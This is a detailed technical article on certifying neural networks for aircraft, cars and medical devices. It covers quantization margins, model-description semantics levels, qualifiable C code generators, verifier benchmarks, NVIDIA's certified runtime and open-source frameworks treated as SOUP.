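The rounding error is at most half a step, but the clipping error has no limit. The 9.1 in the last row could come from an image unlike any in the calibration set. A range ten times as wide would have avoided the clipping, but would also have made the steps ten times as large and rounded every value below about 0.31 to zero.

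Quantization is most likely to degrade a model's performance in rare conditions. If 1% of images show road works, a random calibration set of 512 images, the size Sai Sidharth D used, contains about five of them, and another construction site may well produce values outside the range recorded during calibration.

The quantizer's arithmetic is easy to check because, once the team has fixed the scale and zero point, the formula gives a single correct value for every stored weight. A short independent program can recompute them all and would detect, for example, a quantizer that rounds 40.5 up to 41 when the correct value is 40. This check does not show whether the quantized network still performs well enough.

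### Trained model, model description and target model

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research center ONERA, addresses how far a deployed aviation model may differ from the trained one. It distinguishes the trained model, which exists in the training framework, from the target model, which is the same network as implemented on the aircraft's computer, including the hardware and its configuration. The draft standard ED-324 places a model description between the two. This description is a complete and unambiguous record of the network's operators, connections and weights, and it omits anything that matters only for training, such as the loss function. The people who write the flight software work from it.

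ED-324 requires the target model to preserve the description's semantics, so that the team does not have to repeat all its earlier verification on the aircraft's computer. An earlier paper, *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023), took this to mean that the device should reproduce exactly what the training framework computes. Valot's group, which also includes Pagetti, considers that this would take a great deal of work, because the team would have to reverse-engineer the framework's code and start again with each new version. Under the group's own definition, the target model preserves the semantics if it still meets every performance requirement that the trained model met.

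Under objective IMP-01 of EASA's concept paper, applicants set the expected tolerances between the outputs of the trained model and the deployed one. They may change the arithmetic, for example to fixed-point numbers, if the behavior stays within those tolerances. A change that affects behavior or performance has to go back to the learning phase and be verified there.

How closely the models can agree depends on how much the description specifies. Valot and colleagues define four levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

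| Level | What the description specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Operators as mathematical functions | *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ |
| SL1 | Number formats, and what happens outside their range | The result of 127 + 1 in 8-bit integers |
| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations used for functions such as tanh | (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂) + *w*₃*x*₃ |
| SL3 | Registers, arithmetic units and rounding on a particular chip | Whether the chip rounds after each multiplication |

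The trained and deployed models produce bit-identical outputs if they match at SL3. If they match only at a lower level, their outputs can differ, so the trained model must exceed its performance requirement by enough to allow for the difference.

### Deriving the margin

For an input *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the correct answer, *m*(*x*) the trained model's answer and *t*(*x*) the target model's answer. The target model's error has two parts:

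*t*(*x*) − *f*(*x*) = [*t*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)] + [*m*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)]

By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

|*t*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ |*t*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)| + |*m*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)|

Suppose the requirement allows errors of at most *R*, and the trained model's largest error is *E*. If the two models never differ by more than ε, the target model's largest error is at most ε + *E*. It meets the requirement whenever

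ε ≤ *R* − *E*

The margin is therefore the error the requirement allows minus the trained model's error. If the trained model only just meets the requirement, the margin is zero and the deployed model must be an exact copy. The same subtraction works for mean absolute error. Other metrics need their own formulas, and the team uses the smallest of all the margins.

Deriving the margin is more principled than common practice. According to *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026), most tests of numerical kernels use hand-picked tolerances that developers copy from test to test and rarely revisit. A derived margin also makes the work easier to divide, because the people implementing the network need only the margin and the trained model's outputs, and can compare the deployed model with the trained one on unlabelled recordings.

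### The aircraft weight estimator

Valot and colleagues tried the method on a network that estimates an aircraft's weight. It is an LSTM, a type of network that processes a series of measurements in order. It takes 16 successive samples of 20 quantities and returns one number. On 4,288 test samples, the trained model's results included these:

| Metric | Trained model | Requirement | Margin for the target model |
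|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | At most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | At most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Size of the average error (bias) | 0.017 | At most 0.03 | 0.012 |
| *R*² | 0.841 | At least 0.83 | 0.008 |

(The subtraction gives 0.45 in the first row and 0.013 in the third, presumably because the published figures are rounded.) *R*² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the correct answers, so a perfect model scores 1. It gives the smallest margin, 0.008, and the group held every version of the target model to it:

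| Number format | Computer | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | Server | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | Server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | Embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
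| 14-bit integers | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | Server | 0.03 | No |

The two 16-bit floating-point formats take up the same memory, but bfloat16 keeps three fewer significant bits. The group used the commercial tool SCADE to generate C code for the embedded processor. They ran the reduced formats only on an Intel server, so the experiment does not show how those formats would behave on flight hardware. The group did not try 8-bit integers, the format in the lane-marking example, but these would very probably have failed, since 10-bit integers did.

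A "no" in the table means only that the rule cannot guarantee the requirement. The bfloat16 figure is the largest of 4,288 differences, and if most of the others were much smaller, *R*² may have stayed above 0.83. A team with labelled data can calculate *R*² directly.

A "yes" is also less certain than it looks, because the formula behind the 0.008 is too generous. To limit the change in the mean squared error, Valot and colleagues use

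ε² + 2ε · |bias|

This is correct if the target model differs from the trained one by the same amount on every sample. Differences that vary in sign can increase the mean squared error more. Suppose the trained model makes two errors, +0.1 and −0.1, so its bias is zero. If the target model moves each answer 0.01 further from the truth, the mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.0121, an increase of 0.0021. The formula allows for an increase of only 0.0001.

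Replacing the bias with the mean absolute error gives a limit that always holds, which is exactly 0.0021 in this example. For the weight estimator, the published figures imply a variance of about 0.005 / (1 − 0.841), or 0.031, which reduces the margin from 0.008 to about 0.003. The 32-bit versions and the 14-bit and 16-bit integer versions still pass. The 16-bit floating-point version has a difference of 0.003, too close to the margin to tell from rounded figures whether it passes.

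### Inputs that nobody tested

The derivation assumes that the two models never differ by more than ε, but the experiment only checked this on the test samples. If 4,288 independent random samples all stay within the margin, a team can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.07% of such inputs would exceed it. An estimator that runs once a second could still exceed the margin two or three times an hour. Samples from the same flight resemble each other, so the evidence may be weaker than 4,288 independent samples would provide.

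Valot and colleagues used sampling for simplicity. They suggest that later work could prove the margin, or that the model description could state a maximum probability of exceeding it. EASA expects that applicants will need specific verification methods, such as formal methods, to show that conversion and optimization preserved the model's properties.

It is easy to derive a formal error bound but hard to derive a useful one. Suppose a layer computes a sum of *n* products *wₖxₖ*. If quantization changes each weight by at most *a* and each input by at most *b*, the sum changes by at most

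*a* · Σ |*xₖ*| + *b* · Σ |*wₖ*| + *n* · *a* · *b*

The result is the input error *b* for the next layer, so the middle term multiplies the error by Σ |*wₖ*| in every layer. If that factor is 3, an error of 0.004 could grow to 0.004 × 3¹⁰, or about 236, after ten more layers. Real errors partly cancel, so the true difference is probably far smaller, but a bound of 236 is too loose for a team whose margin is 0.008. Verification tools get tighter bounds by considering only a small region of inputs, such as slight variations of one image. EASA observes, in its discussion of robustness, that formal methods appear limited to such local evaluations.

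*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that verification tools often treat a network's numbers as real numbers, although devices compute with finite precision. A proof from such a tool holds at level SL0 but may fail for the program that runs on the device. An abstract from the programming conference PLDI (2026) reports that numerical differences on embedded devices are breaking verification guarantees. It describes existing quantization schemes as either static, which are sound but use more power, or dynamic, which are unsound.

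VNN-LIB is a common language for writing queries for verification tools. Its first version could describe only one network at a time. Users worked around this limit by merging networks before verification, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. Version 2.0 accepts several networks and records the number format of each. A team could therefore use it to check whether any input in a given range makes the outputs of the trained and quantized models differ by more than ε, though this check may not be feasible for a network with millions of weights.

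### Rare classes and close decisions

Pruning and quantization lowered the average score of Sai Sidharth D's street-scene network by only 0.8 points. But if the average weights the 19 classes equally, the total loss across them is about 15 points. The average would be the same whether every class lost 0.8 points or traffic signs lost all 15 and the other classes lost none. In a talk listed in the program of the 2026 DATE workshop *Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, David Defour of the University of Perpignan argues that quantization and reduced precision are more than negligible noise and can, in some cases, change what a network does.

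A team can guard against this by working out a margin for each important class. For example, under the earlier requirement, the lane network must fail on at most 6% of road-works images, and the team must show this with 95% confidence on about 3,300 images. To pass, the network can fail on no more than about 175 of them. If the trained model fails on 165, quantization can add only about ten failures.

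For a classifier, a small change in the scores matters only if it changes which class comes first. If each score can move by up to ε, the leading class can lose ε while the runner-up gains ε, so the decision cannot change as long as the lead is more than 2ε. With an ε of 0.1, the decision cannot change if the top two scores are 2.0 and 0.5, but it can if they are 1.05 and 0.95.

Valot and colleagues use this to find a margin for accuracy. They try a series of values for ε, calculate the worst accuracy that each could cause, and choose the largest ε that still meets the requirement. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 images right, but in 12 of those the correct class leads by less than 2ε. The worst-case accuracy is 93.8%, so this ε is too large if the requirement is 94%. The group tested only networks that estimate a quantity, so there is no evidence yet of how large a margin the method would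 give a real classifier.

Quantization tends to flip decisions where a network's top scores are close. In a lane network, these are likely to be decisions about faint or unusual markings. Overall accuracy may not reveal the changes, since 30 newly wrong answers and 30 newly right ones cancel out. The team should therefore count changed decisions in each class as well as errors.

### Tool errors that fit inside the margin

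A margin protects the performance requirement but can miss large tool errors. The 32-bit version of the weight estimator differed from the trained model by 0.0000007, and the published margin is more than 10,000 times as large. If a faulty code generator had shifted every estimate by 0.005, the difference would still have been within the margin.

Valot and colleagues had many opportunities to introduce a fault, because they always had to alter the exported ONNX model before a code generator would accept it. None of the open-source generators they considered supported the LSTM operator, so they rebuilt the LSTM network by hand in SCADE. They note that without a qualified tool, enough experience in service, or a review of both models, it is unclear whether the new model is equivalent to the original.

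A team can find more of these faults by checking each step separately. It first converts the network in 32-bit arithmetic and compares the outputs within a tight tolerance. It then quantizes the network and applies the margin. Finally, it compares the compiled program with the quantized model instead of the original.

The team can often require identical results in this last comparison, because computers add whole numbers without rounding. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold about 131,000 such products, added in any order, without overflowing. The program rounds only when it rescales a layer's results for the next layer, and the model description can specify exactly how. The team then has good evidence for giving its compiler a better tool error detection (TD) rating, even though quantization has changed the network.

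For 8-bit networks, it is probably better to treat quantization as part of the design. The team would verify the quantized model against all the requirements, as EASA asks teams to do when a change affects behavior, and include that model in the description.

### ONNX as a specification, and SONNX

A model description is useful only if everyone reads it the same way. Frameworks can differ even on max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. Gauffriau and colleagues explain that Keras can pad an image only on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch pads opposite sides equally. Take the row 1, 5, 2, 3, 4 and windows of two. Keras pads the right end and returns 5, 3, 4. PyTorch pads both ends and returns 1, 5, 4. The results have the same length, so no later step would report an error. The group chose a less common format, NNEF, for its descriptions because more effort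 had gone into specifying it formally.

Valot and colleagues chose ONNX because many tools support it, but found that it more or less reaches level SL0, with critical details missing from some operators. ONNX falls short of SL1 because it records number formats but doesn't define what happens when a result is out of range. The quantization operator is an exception, since its definition covers both clipping and rounding. Roy and colleagues state that ONNX as a whole still has no formal semantics.

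Writing one would be a large job. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a verification tool, counted 193 operators. The operator set was at version 18 in 2023 and has now reached at least version 28.

A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) has been defining a subset of ONNX for safety-related use since 2024. Airbus and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry lead it, according to the institute's internship notice *Élaboration d’un environnement de simulation d’applications LET distribuées* (2025). The group aims to make ONNX precise enough for certification without departing from the standard.

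SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code published with a 2026 paper, shows the project's method. The developers first describe each operator in words, in mathematics and with examples. They then use Why3, a program verification tool, to write a formal definition of the mathematical result and a formal step-by-step program. After proving that the program refines the definition, they extract C code from the program. The C code fixes the order of the operations, so it comes close to level SL2, although a compiler may still change the rounding.

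A second 2026 paper extends the method from single operators to whole ONNX graphs. *Dependable AI*, a statement by member company Critical Software, proposes testing faster implementations against the verified code, which would serve as an oracle (a trusted source of correct answers). This would give a compiler team the independent reference that PyTorch's own tests lack. Aidge, an open-source tool for deploying networks on small devices, has begun to adopt the SONNX subset.

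The published code covers only some operators, and in May 2026 Roy and colleagues noted that the group had not announced a release date for the full profile. A team with a small vision network does not need all 193 operators and could follow the same pattern to write its own specification for the few dozen it uses.

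## Qualifiable code generators and safety-certified inference runtimes

Even a precise model description needs software to execute it on the device. A team can use a tool to generate plain source code for its network and put that code through ordinary software certification, or it can buy an inference runtime that a certification body has already assessed and load the network into it as data. Generated code tends to be slow, but engineers can inspect it line by line. With a certified runtime, the team can use a GPU but has to trust a lot of software that it cannot review.

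### From layers to C code

ACETONE is an open-source code generator for aircraft software, developed at ONERA and partner institutions in Toulouse. *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (2023), a slide presentation on ACETONE, lists the DO-178C requirements the tool is meant to satisfy. Engineers must be able to trace the generated code back to the model and compute a tight limit on the code's running time. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) had already proposed converting Keras networks to C to obtain such limits.

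Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, describe how the tool works:

1. A parser reads the model description, such as an ONNX file, and creates an object for each layer. The object records the layer's operation, the layers that supply its inputs and the layers that use its output.
2. A scheduler puts the layers in order, so that each one comes after the layers it depends on.
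3. The generator goes through this list and prints a block of C for each layer from a template, which users can replace with their own.
4. Short loops between the blocks copy each layer's output to the next layer's input. The outputs are in arrays whose size and place in memory never change.

A reviewer can therefore match every layer in the description to one block of C. According to *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, by Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, this tracing must reach the executable program for level A software and the source code for levels B and C, while tests are enough for level D. The researchers are helping to build Aidge, which is meant to label each layer identically in the model and the source code. In their view, the modules that usually deploy TensorFlow and PyTorch networks are proprietary or opaque,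 and so do not meet basic certification requirements.

A short script can compare every weight in the C file that ACETONE generates with the model description. If the team also reviews and tests the code, it may not have to qualify the generator, just as aircraft makers rarely qualify their compilers. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues describe the generated code as easy to certify but don't claim this about the generator.

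ONERA's *ACETONE* repository includes a program that compares the output of the compiled C code with Keras's output. Its two main examples use 1,000 inputs each. Users can choose whether the code computes convolutions with six nested loops or as a matrix multiplication. These methods may add numbers in different orders, so a team that changes the setting should repeat the comparison.

### Worst-case execution time

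A program's worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest it can take to run on a given processor, whatever the input. A lane-keeping system that occasionally fails to respond in time could leave the car without a steering correction when it needs one.

Measurements cannot establish the worst-case execution time (WCET), because the slowest case may not have occurred yet. In one of Aït-Aïssa's tests, a layer took about 500,000 processor cycles in nine out of ten measurements and about twice as long in the other. Static analysis instead calculates an upper limit on the execution time from the compiled program and a model of the processor. The ACETONE developers use an analyzer called OTAWA for this.

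To find a limit, the analyzer must know how often each loop can repeat. In many programs this depends on the data, but in the networks that ACETONE supports, the layer sizes determine it. Suppose a layer slides six 5 × 5 filters over a gray image and produces 28 × 28 values per filter. It always performs

6 · 28 · 28 · 25 = 117,600

multiplications. If each takes at most 20 cycles, including memory access, they take at most 2,352,000 cycles in total.

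The result also depends on the processor model. OTAWA had no model of the Texas Instruments chip the group used for its measurements, so the group calculated limits for a different ARM chip. These limits show how much a change to the program helps, but they are not guaranteed to hold for the chip in the experiment.

### Dividing a network among cores

ACETONE originally produced code for a single processor core. The 2026 extension divides the layers among several cores, which makes scheduling much harder. Each layer has a WCET, and a result takes time to travel between cores. If layer *v* needs the output of layer *u*, the start time *s* of *v* and the finish time *f* of *u* must satisfy

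*s*(*v*) ≥ *f*(*u*) + *w*(*u*, *v*)

where *w* is the transfer time, or zero if both layers run on the same core. A core can run only one layer at a time, and the goal is to finish the last layer as early as possible.

Computing the same layer twice can help. Suppose layer A takes 10 units of time. Layers B and C both need its output and take 30 and 34 units, and layer D combines their results in 5 units. A transfer takes 4 units.

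| Schedule | C starts | D starts | Network finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 40 | 74 | 79 |
| Two cores, with A on one of them | 14 | 48 | 53 |
| Two cores, with A on both | 10 | 44 | 49 |

With A on both cores, C does not have to wait for a transfer.

No known method finds the best schedule quickly for every large network. With a limit of one hour per problem, an optimization solver found no schedules using an earlier formulation. Using the group's simpler formulation, it always found at least one, though often without proving that it was the best. For graphs of 50 layers, the solver took at least 54 minutes on average. A rule of thumb that duplicates layers when this reduces waiting took at most two minutes and produced schedules that were about as good when there were many cores.

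The group used this rule to divide a network based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, among four cores:

| | One core (billion cycles) | Four cores (billion cycles) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated limit, whole network | 29.0 | 26.8 | 8% |
| Calculated limit, part with parallel branches | 4.81 | 2.60 | 46% |
| Measured time, whole network | 2.42 | 2.22 | 8% |
| Measured time, part with parallel branches | 0.272 | 0.186 | 31% |

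The overall gain is small because two large convolutions near the start, which must run one after the other, make up 83% of the calculated limit. A user can split such convolutions into parallel branches beforehand, but ACETONE does not do this automatically.

The measured gain of 8% may also be too high. The part with parallel branches saved 0.086 billion cycles, and the remaining layers took almost the same time in both versions. The published layer times add up to a reduction of only about 4%.

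Cores that share memory also slow each other down. Reading the input took 3.4 times as many cycles on four cores as on one. The group did not analyze this interference and assumed that a margin added to every WCET would cover it. An applicant would have to justify the size of that margin, which may be the hardest part of the timing argument.

At a billion cycles per second, the four-core version would need 2.2 seconds per image, while a camera that takes 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. This code is therefore far too slow for a lane-keeping network of similar size, but it could be fast enough for a small network that processes a few sensor readings.

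### Which networks the generators support

ACETONE supports only feed-forward networks, in which data moves from input to output without loops. This excludes the LSTM in the aircraft weight estimator, which Valot and colleagues had to rebuild by hand in SCADE.

They also tested a simpler network that estimates the loads on an aircraft and has only three fully connected layers. On the embedded processor, the C code from ACETONE and from onnx2c, another open-source generator, differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007, well within the allowed margin of 0.015.

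| Generator | Availability | Input | Support for the weight estimator's LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACETONE | Open source | ONNX, Keras and two other formats | No |
| onnx2c | Open source | ONNX | No |
| SCADE | Commercial | A model that engineers design in SCADE | Yes, after engineers rebuilt the network by hand |

Someone has to write and check a C template for each operator, and developers have concentrated on the convolutional and fully connected layers that small vision and control networks use. The gap in LSTM support has little to do with how new the operator is, since LSTMs date from 1997.

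Other commercial tools start from a trained network. dSPACE's *Neural Net Coder* generates C code and includes back-to-back tests, which run the original network and the generated code on the same inputs and compare the results. This saves work, but the tests come from the same supplier as the generator. A team that relies on them should check that the tests and the generator do not share code, such as the code that reads the model file.

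### Proving that the generated C is correct

Tests cover only some inputs, but software verifiers try to prove that a C program has a certain property for every possible input, or find an input for which it does not. Unlike most tools for verifying neural networks, they account for rounding.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why rounding matters. The function SoftSign, *x* / (|*x*| + 1), should never fall as *x* rises. But in 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, while SoftSign of 15.00000286 is 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input gives a number just above 16, where neighboring 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16, and rounding makes the denominator slightly too large.

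The group tested eight verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 problems with known answers. Each problem is a C program containing a function, a layer or a whole network, along with a property to prove. onnx2c and another generator, keras2c, produced the code for the networks. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per problem:

| Verifier | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
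| CBMC | 371 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 |

On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. They solved 42% of the problems about single layers but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. In the category based on reinforcement learning, only CBMC solved any. These networks have a few hundred neurons at most, so the verifiers are far from being able to handle a network for camera images.

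Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms, which waste time but do not conceal faults. The other ten, all from PeSCo, each reported a faulty program as safe. A team that dropped a test because of such a result could have shipped the fault.

The verifiers have improved since *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version of the benchmark, but not steadily. That version led ESBMC's developers to an error in one of their proof methods. On the newer benchmark, ESBMC's wrong answers fell from 295 to none in 2024. Its 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version made no mistakes but solved only 114. Everyone who wrote the newer study is involved in developing ESBMC, though they tested it without changing it.

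These results are about what functions and networks compute, so they do not show that simpler questions, such as whether a loop ever reads outside its array, would be hard for verifiers. The fixed loops in ACETONE's code should make such questions much easier, so a team could prove that the code has no memory errors and use tests to check its numerical results.

### NVIDIA's certified runtime

A chip maker can spread the cost of certifying a runtime over many customers. NVIDIA includes a runtime in DRIVE OS, its operating system for cars. In December 2022, Wessling reported in *NVIDIA DRIVE OS earns safety certification* that the German certification company TÜV SÜD had found that DRIVE OS 5.2 met ISO 26262 at ASIL B. This version includes TensorRT and NVIDIA's CUDA libraries for computing on GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Driving Toward a Safer Future*.

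The status of later versions is less clear:

| Version | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE OS 5.2 | Certified to ASIL B | Wessling |
| DriveOS 6.0 | Conforms to ASIL D, "pending certification release" in January 2025 | TechPowerUp |
| DriveOS, no version given | Certified "up to ASIL D" in 2025 | NVIDIA |
| DriveOS 7 on the Thor chip | "Targeting" ASIL D | NVIDIA |

TechPowerUp (2025) reprinted a company announcement, and NVIDIA (2025) made the "up to ASIL D" claim in a slide presentation. "Up to" does not establish whether every component, including the inference runtime, reached that level. NVIDIA describes DriveOS 7 as aiming for ASIL D, which does not mean it is certified. The certificate and accompanying report are much better evidence, because a buyer can check them for the exact version, components and conditions of use.

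NVIDIA says its Orin chip meets ASIL D requirements for avoiding design mistakes but only ASIL B requirements for handling random hardware faults. That would be enough for Guo's lane-keeping example, which has an ASIL B goal. An ASIL D function would need additional protection, such as an independent second computer.

The Khronos Group, an industry consortium, publishes safety-critical versions of programming interfaces, such as Vulkan SC for GPUs. These are specifications, so a chip maker that follows one must still have its own driver assessed.

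### What the certificate covers

According to NVIDIA's release notes (2024), the standard package of TensorRT 8.6.13 for DRIVE OS includes the builder, which compiles the network into an engine. The safety package contains only the runtime, the files needed to write programs for it, and documentation. This runtime works only on the safety version of the QNX operating system and on Orin-class GPUs, and it accepts only engines that the builder made in safety mode with exactly the same TensorRT version.

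Safety mode limits the network to a "restricted subset of network operations that are safety certified", according to an NVIDIA code comment reproduced in docs.rs' *Enum EngineCapability*. The runtime does not support the Deep Learning Accelerator, a separate unit on the same chip. Customers can develop with a proxy runtime on ordinary computers, but NVIDIA states that the proxy is not certified. Tests on the proxy therefore cannot replace final tests on the car's computer.

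A certificate for such a runtime is evidence that it correctly executes the engine it receives, but not that the engine correctly represents the network. If the builder merged two layers of the lane network and lost a weight, the runtime would execute the faulty engine exactly as written. It would do the same if wrong labels or a silent training bug had produced bad weights. The team still has to rate the builder as a tool and verify the engine against its requirements.

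NVIDIA offers some help with the builder. Its guide *Migrating Safety Runtime Code from TensorRT 10.x to 11.x* describes a tool that checks the GPU kernels in both their source form and an intermediate compiler format. The guide also refers to a safety tools manual for a "safety element out of context" (SEooC), the ISO 26262 term for a component developed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier has to assume how customers will use the component, and each customer must check that those assumptions hold in its own vehicle.

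A new runtime version can change more than the list of supported operators. TensorRT 10 checked whether a network was within the certified subset before building it, while version 11 checks during the build. A function that teams may have used for this check can now accept a network that the build then rejects. The builder may also produce engines that use several parallel streams of GPU work, and an older application that was not written to handle them can fail while running. A carmaker that upgrades the runtime must therefore review its own software as well as the new certificate.

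### Speed, coverage and timing

A certified runtime is usually slower than the ordinary version. NVIDIA warns that inference can take significantly longer because the safety runtime has fewer kernels, supports fewer operations and limits the size of arrays. For some networks, engineers can rearrange the operations to recover some of the speed. NVIDIA recommends that customers send it sample networks as early as possible, which suggests that a team should choose its architecture with the certified runtime's limits in mind. Otherwise, a team that trains a network with a new type of layer may be unable to deploy it, or may have to write and assess its own replacement for that layer.

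GPU timing is harder to bound than CPU timing. Static analysis needs a detailed model of the processor, and OTAWA lacked one even for the ordinary ARM cores in Aït-Aïssa's experiment. GPUs run thousands of operations at once, and their makers publish less about how the hardware schedules them. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues think the aviation industry is not yet ready to use dedicated accelerators on aircraft, and propose ordinary multi-core processors for small and medium-sized networks.

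NVIDIA's certificates would be of limited use to an aviation team, because ISO 26262 is a standard for cars and the TensorRT release notes state that NVIDIA's products are not designed or warranted for aircraft or medical equipment.

Carmakers can partly work around the timing problem by measuring the network's running time under heavy load and adding a watchdog, a simple independent timer that reacts if a result is late. If a lane-keeping result is late, the car could warn the driver and switch the function off. This is acceptable only if the driver can take over quickly, so it would not work for a function that has to keep running after a missed deadline.

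The amount of software involved also differs greatly. NVIDIA counts seven million lines of safety-assessed code in its vehicle platform, far more than a carmaker could review itself. For a system like the aircraft weight estimator, a few thousand lines of generated C are easier to defend, because the team can inspect and test all of them. The lane network probably needs the GPU, so its developers would have to rely on the supplier's certificate for the runtime and verify the engine themselves on the car's computer.

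## Open-source frameworks as software of unknown provenance

If a certified runtime lacks an operator that a network needs, a team may have to ship an ordinary open-source library such as PyTorch or ONNX Runtime. The library then becomes part of the product and has to meet the rules for pre-existing software, meaning software written earlier for other purposes. If a company uses PyTorch only to train its network, the tool rules apply instead, even if it installs the same files.

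### Medical devices

IEC 62304 is the software standard for medical devices. Team-NB's *EN 62304:2006* (2015), from the association of European bodies that assess such devices, explains that it covers software inside a device and software that is a device by itself, such as a program that marks suspected tumors on scans. Software of unknown provenance (SOUP) includes third-party operating systems, libraries and algorithms that the manufacturer did not develop under its own process, as IntuitionLabs (2025) puts it. For each SOUP item, the manufacturer has to:

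- identify it by title, supplier and exact version
- state what functions and performance the device needs from it
- state what hardware and software it needs to run
- check whether any anomaly that the supplier has published for this version could lead to a hazardous situation
- plan how to handle its updates, patches and eventual discontinuation.

The second, third and fourth duties apply only where a software failure could injure someone. None of the five duties requires records of how the supplier developed the software, so in principle they can all be met for an open-source library.

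The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives similar guidance in *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), but expects more from manufacturers of the riskiest devices. They should show that the supplier's development methods were adequate, preferably through an audit, but an open-source project with thousands of contributors has no single development department to audit. They should also explain who will maintain the software if the supplier stops.

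A framework used only for training is not SOUP. ISO 13485, the quality management standard for device manufacturers, requires them to validate software they use in production and in their quality system. They can apply that requirement to a training framework.

### Cars and industrial plants

To reuse a software component under ISO 26262 (part 8, clause 12), a team needs tests that cover the component's requirements and a specification that includes its interfaces, its behavior in abnormal conditions and its known errors. At ASIL D, the team must also measure how much of the code the tests execute. The qualification holds only as long as the component stays unchanged. PyTorch's own tests missed most branches of the code in the version that Chen and colleagues studied, so a team aiming for ASIL D would have to write many more tests.

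Clause 12 works best for small components with clear requirements. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8926, now covers software not developed under ISO 26262. According to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), it sets criteria for using such software in safety-related systems, including whether the software needs external mechanisms to detect and control its failures. In the draft, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the team classifies the component and analyzes the impact of using it. For Class II components, the team also evaluates their suitability and verifies how the product uses them. The external mechanisms matter most for a neural network runtime. For example, a second program might check that the lane markings the runtime reports are roughly parallel and move smoothly from one image to the next. This would catch some runtime errors without anyone reviewing the runtime.

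IEC 61508 offers three routes for pre-existing software:

| Route | Argument | Prospects for PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| 1S | The developers followed the standard | None, because they did not |
| 2S | The software has proved itself in use | Poor, because nobody systematically records its silent failures |
| 3S | The team assesses the software afterwards, against requirements it writes for the new use | Possible for a small part of the software |

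Route 3S also requires the team to deal with functions the product does not need, for example by showing that the product cannot call them. Most of PyTorch would be unneeded if a device only ran one trained network.

### The SOUP steps for PyTorch 2.7.0

Suppose the maker of the tumor-marking program wants to ship PyTorch 2.7.0, released in April 2025, to run its network on a GPU. Its SOUP file might begin like this:

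| Step | Possible entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | PyTorch Foundation, version 2.7.0, the build for one CUDA version, and a checksum of the file | The version number is the same for several different builds |
| Requirements | Each convolution result lies within a stated distance of the exact sum; a scan takes at most two seconds | PyTorch's documentation contains no such accuracy limits to copy |
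| Needs | Processor, GPU model, driver and Python version | A driver update can change the results |
| Known anomalies | Open issues, plus bugs that later releases fixed | The project keeps no complete list for each version |
| Maintenance | A person who follows new releases and security notices | PyTorch published six releases in 2025 |

The standard Linux package of this release lists 22 direct dependencies. Fourteen are NVIDIA libraries, one is the GPU language Triton, and seven are general Python packages, such as the algebra library SymPy. Each one that ships with the device is another SOUP item. The package fixes the versions of Triton and the NVIDIA libraries, but sets only a minimum version, or none, for the Python packages. Two engineers who install PyTorch 2.7.0 a month apart can therefore get different software, unless the team keeps its own list of exact versions.

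The anomaly review is the largest job. PyTorch's public tracker had more than 10,000 open issues in 2025, including feature requests and questions. *Demystifying Dependency Bugs in Deep Learning Stack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how long it takes to read that many. The team read 5,577 forum posts and issues and found 446 bugs that arise when deep learning software depends on other software. The work took eight person-months, with two people judging each item independently.

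At that rate, reading 10,000 issues would take about 14 person-months. If the first reading leaves 500 issues that might affect the device, and each takes half a day to assess, that adds 250 working days, or about 12 person-months. One review of PyTorch alone would take roughly two person-years. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since it depends on how many issues the first reading eliminates.

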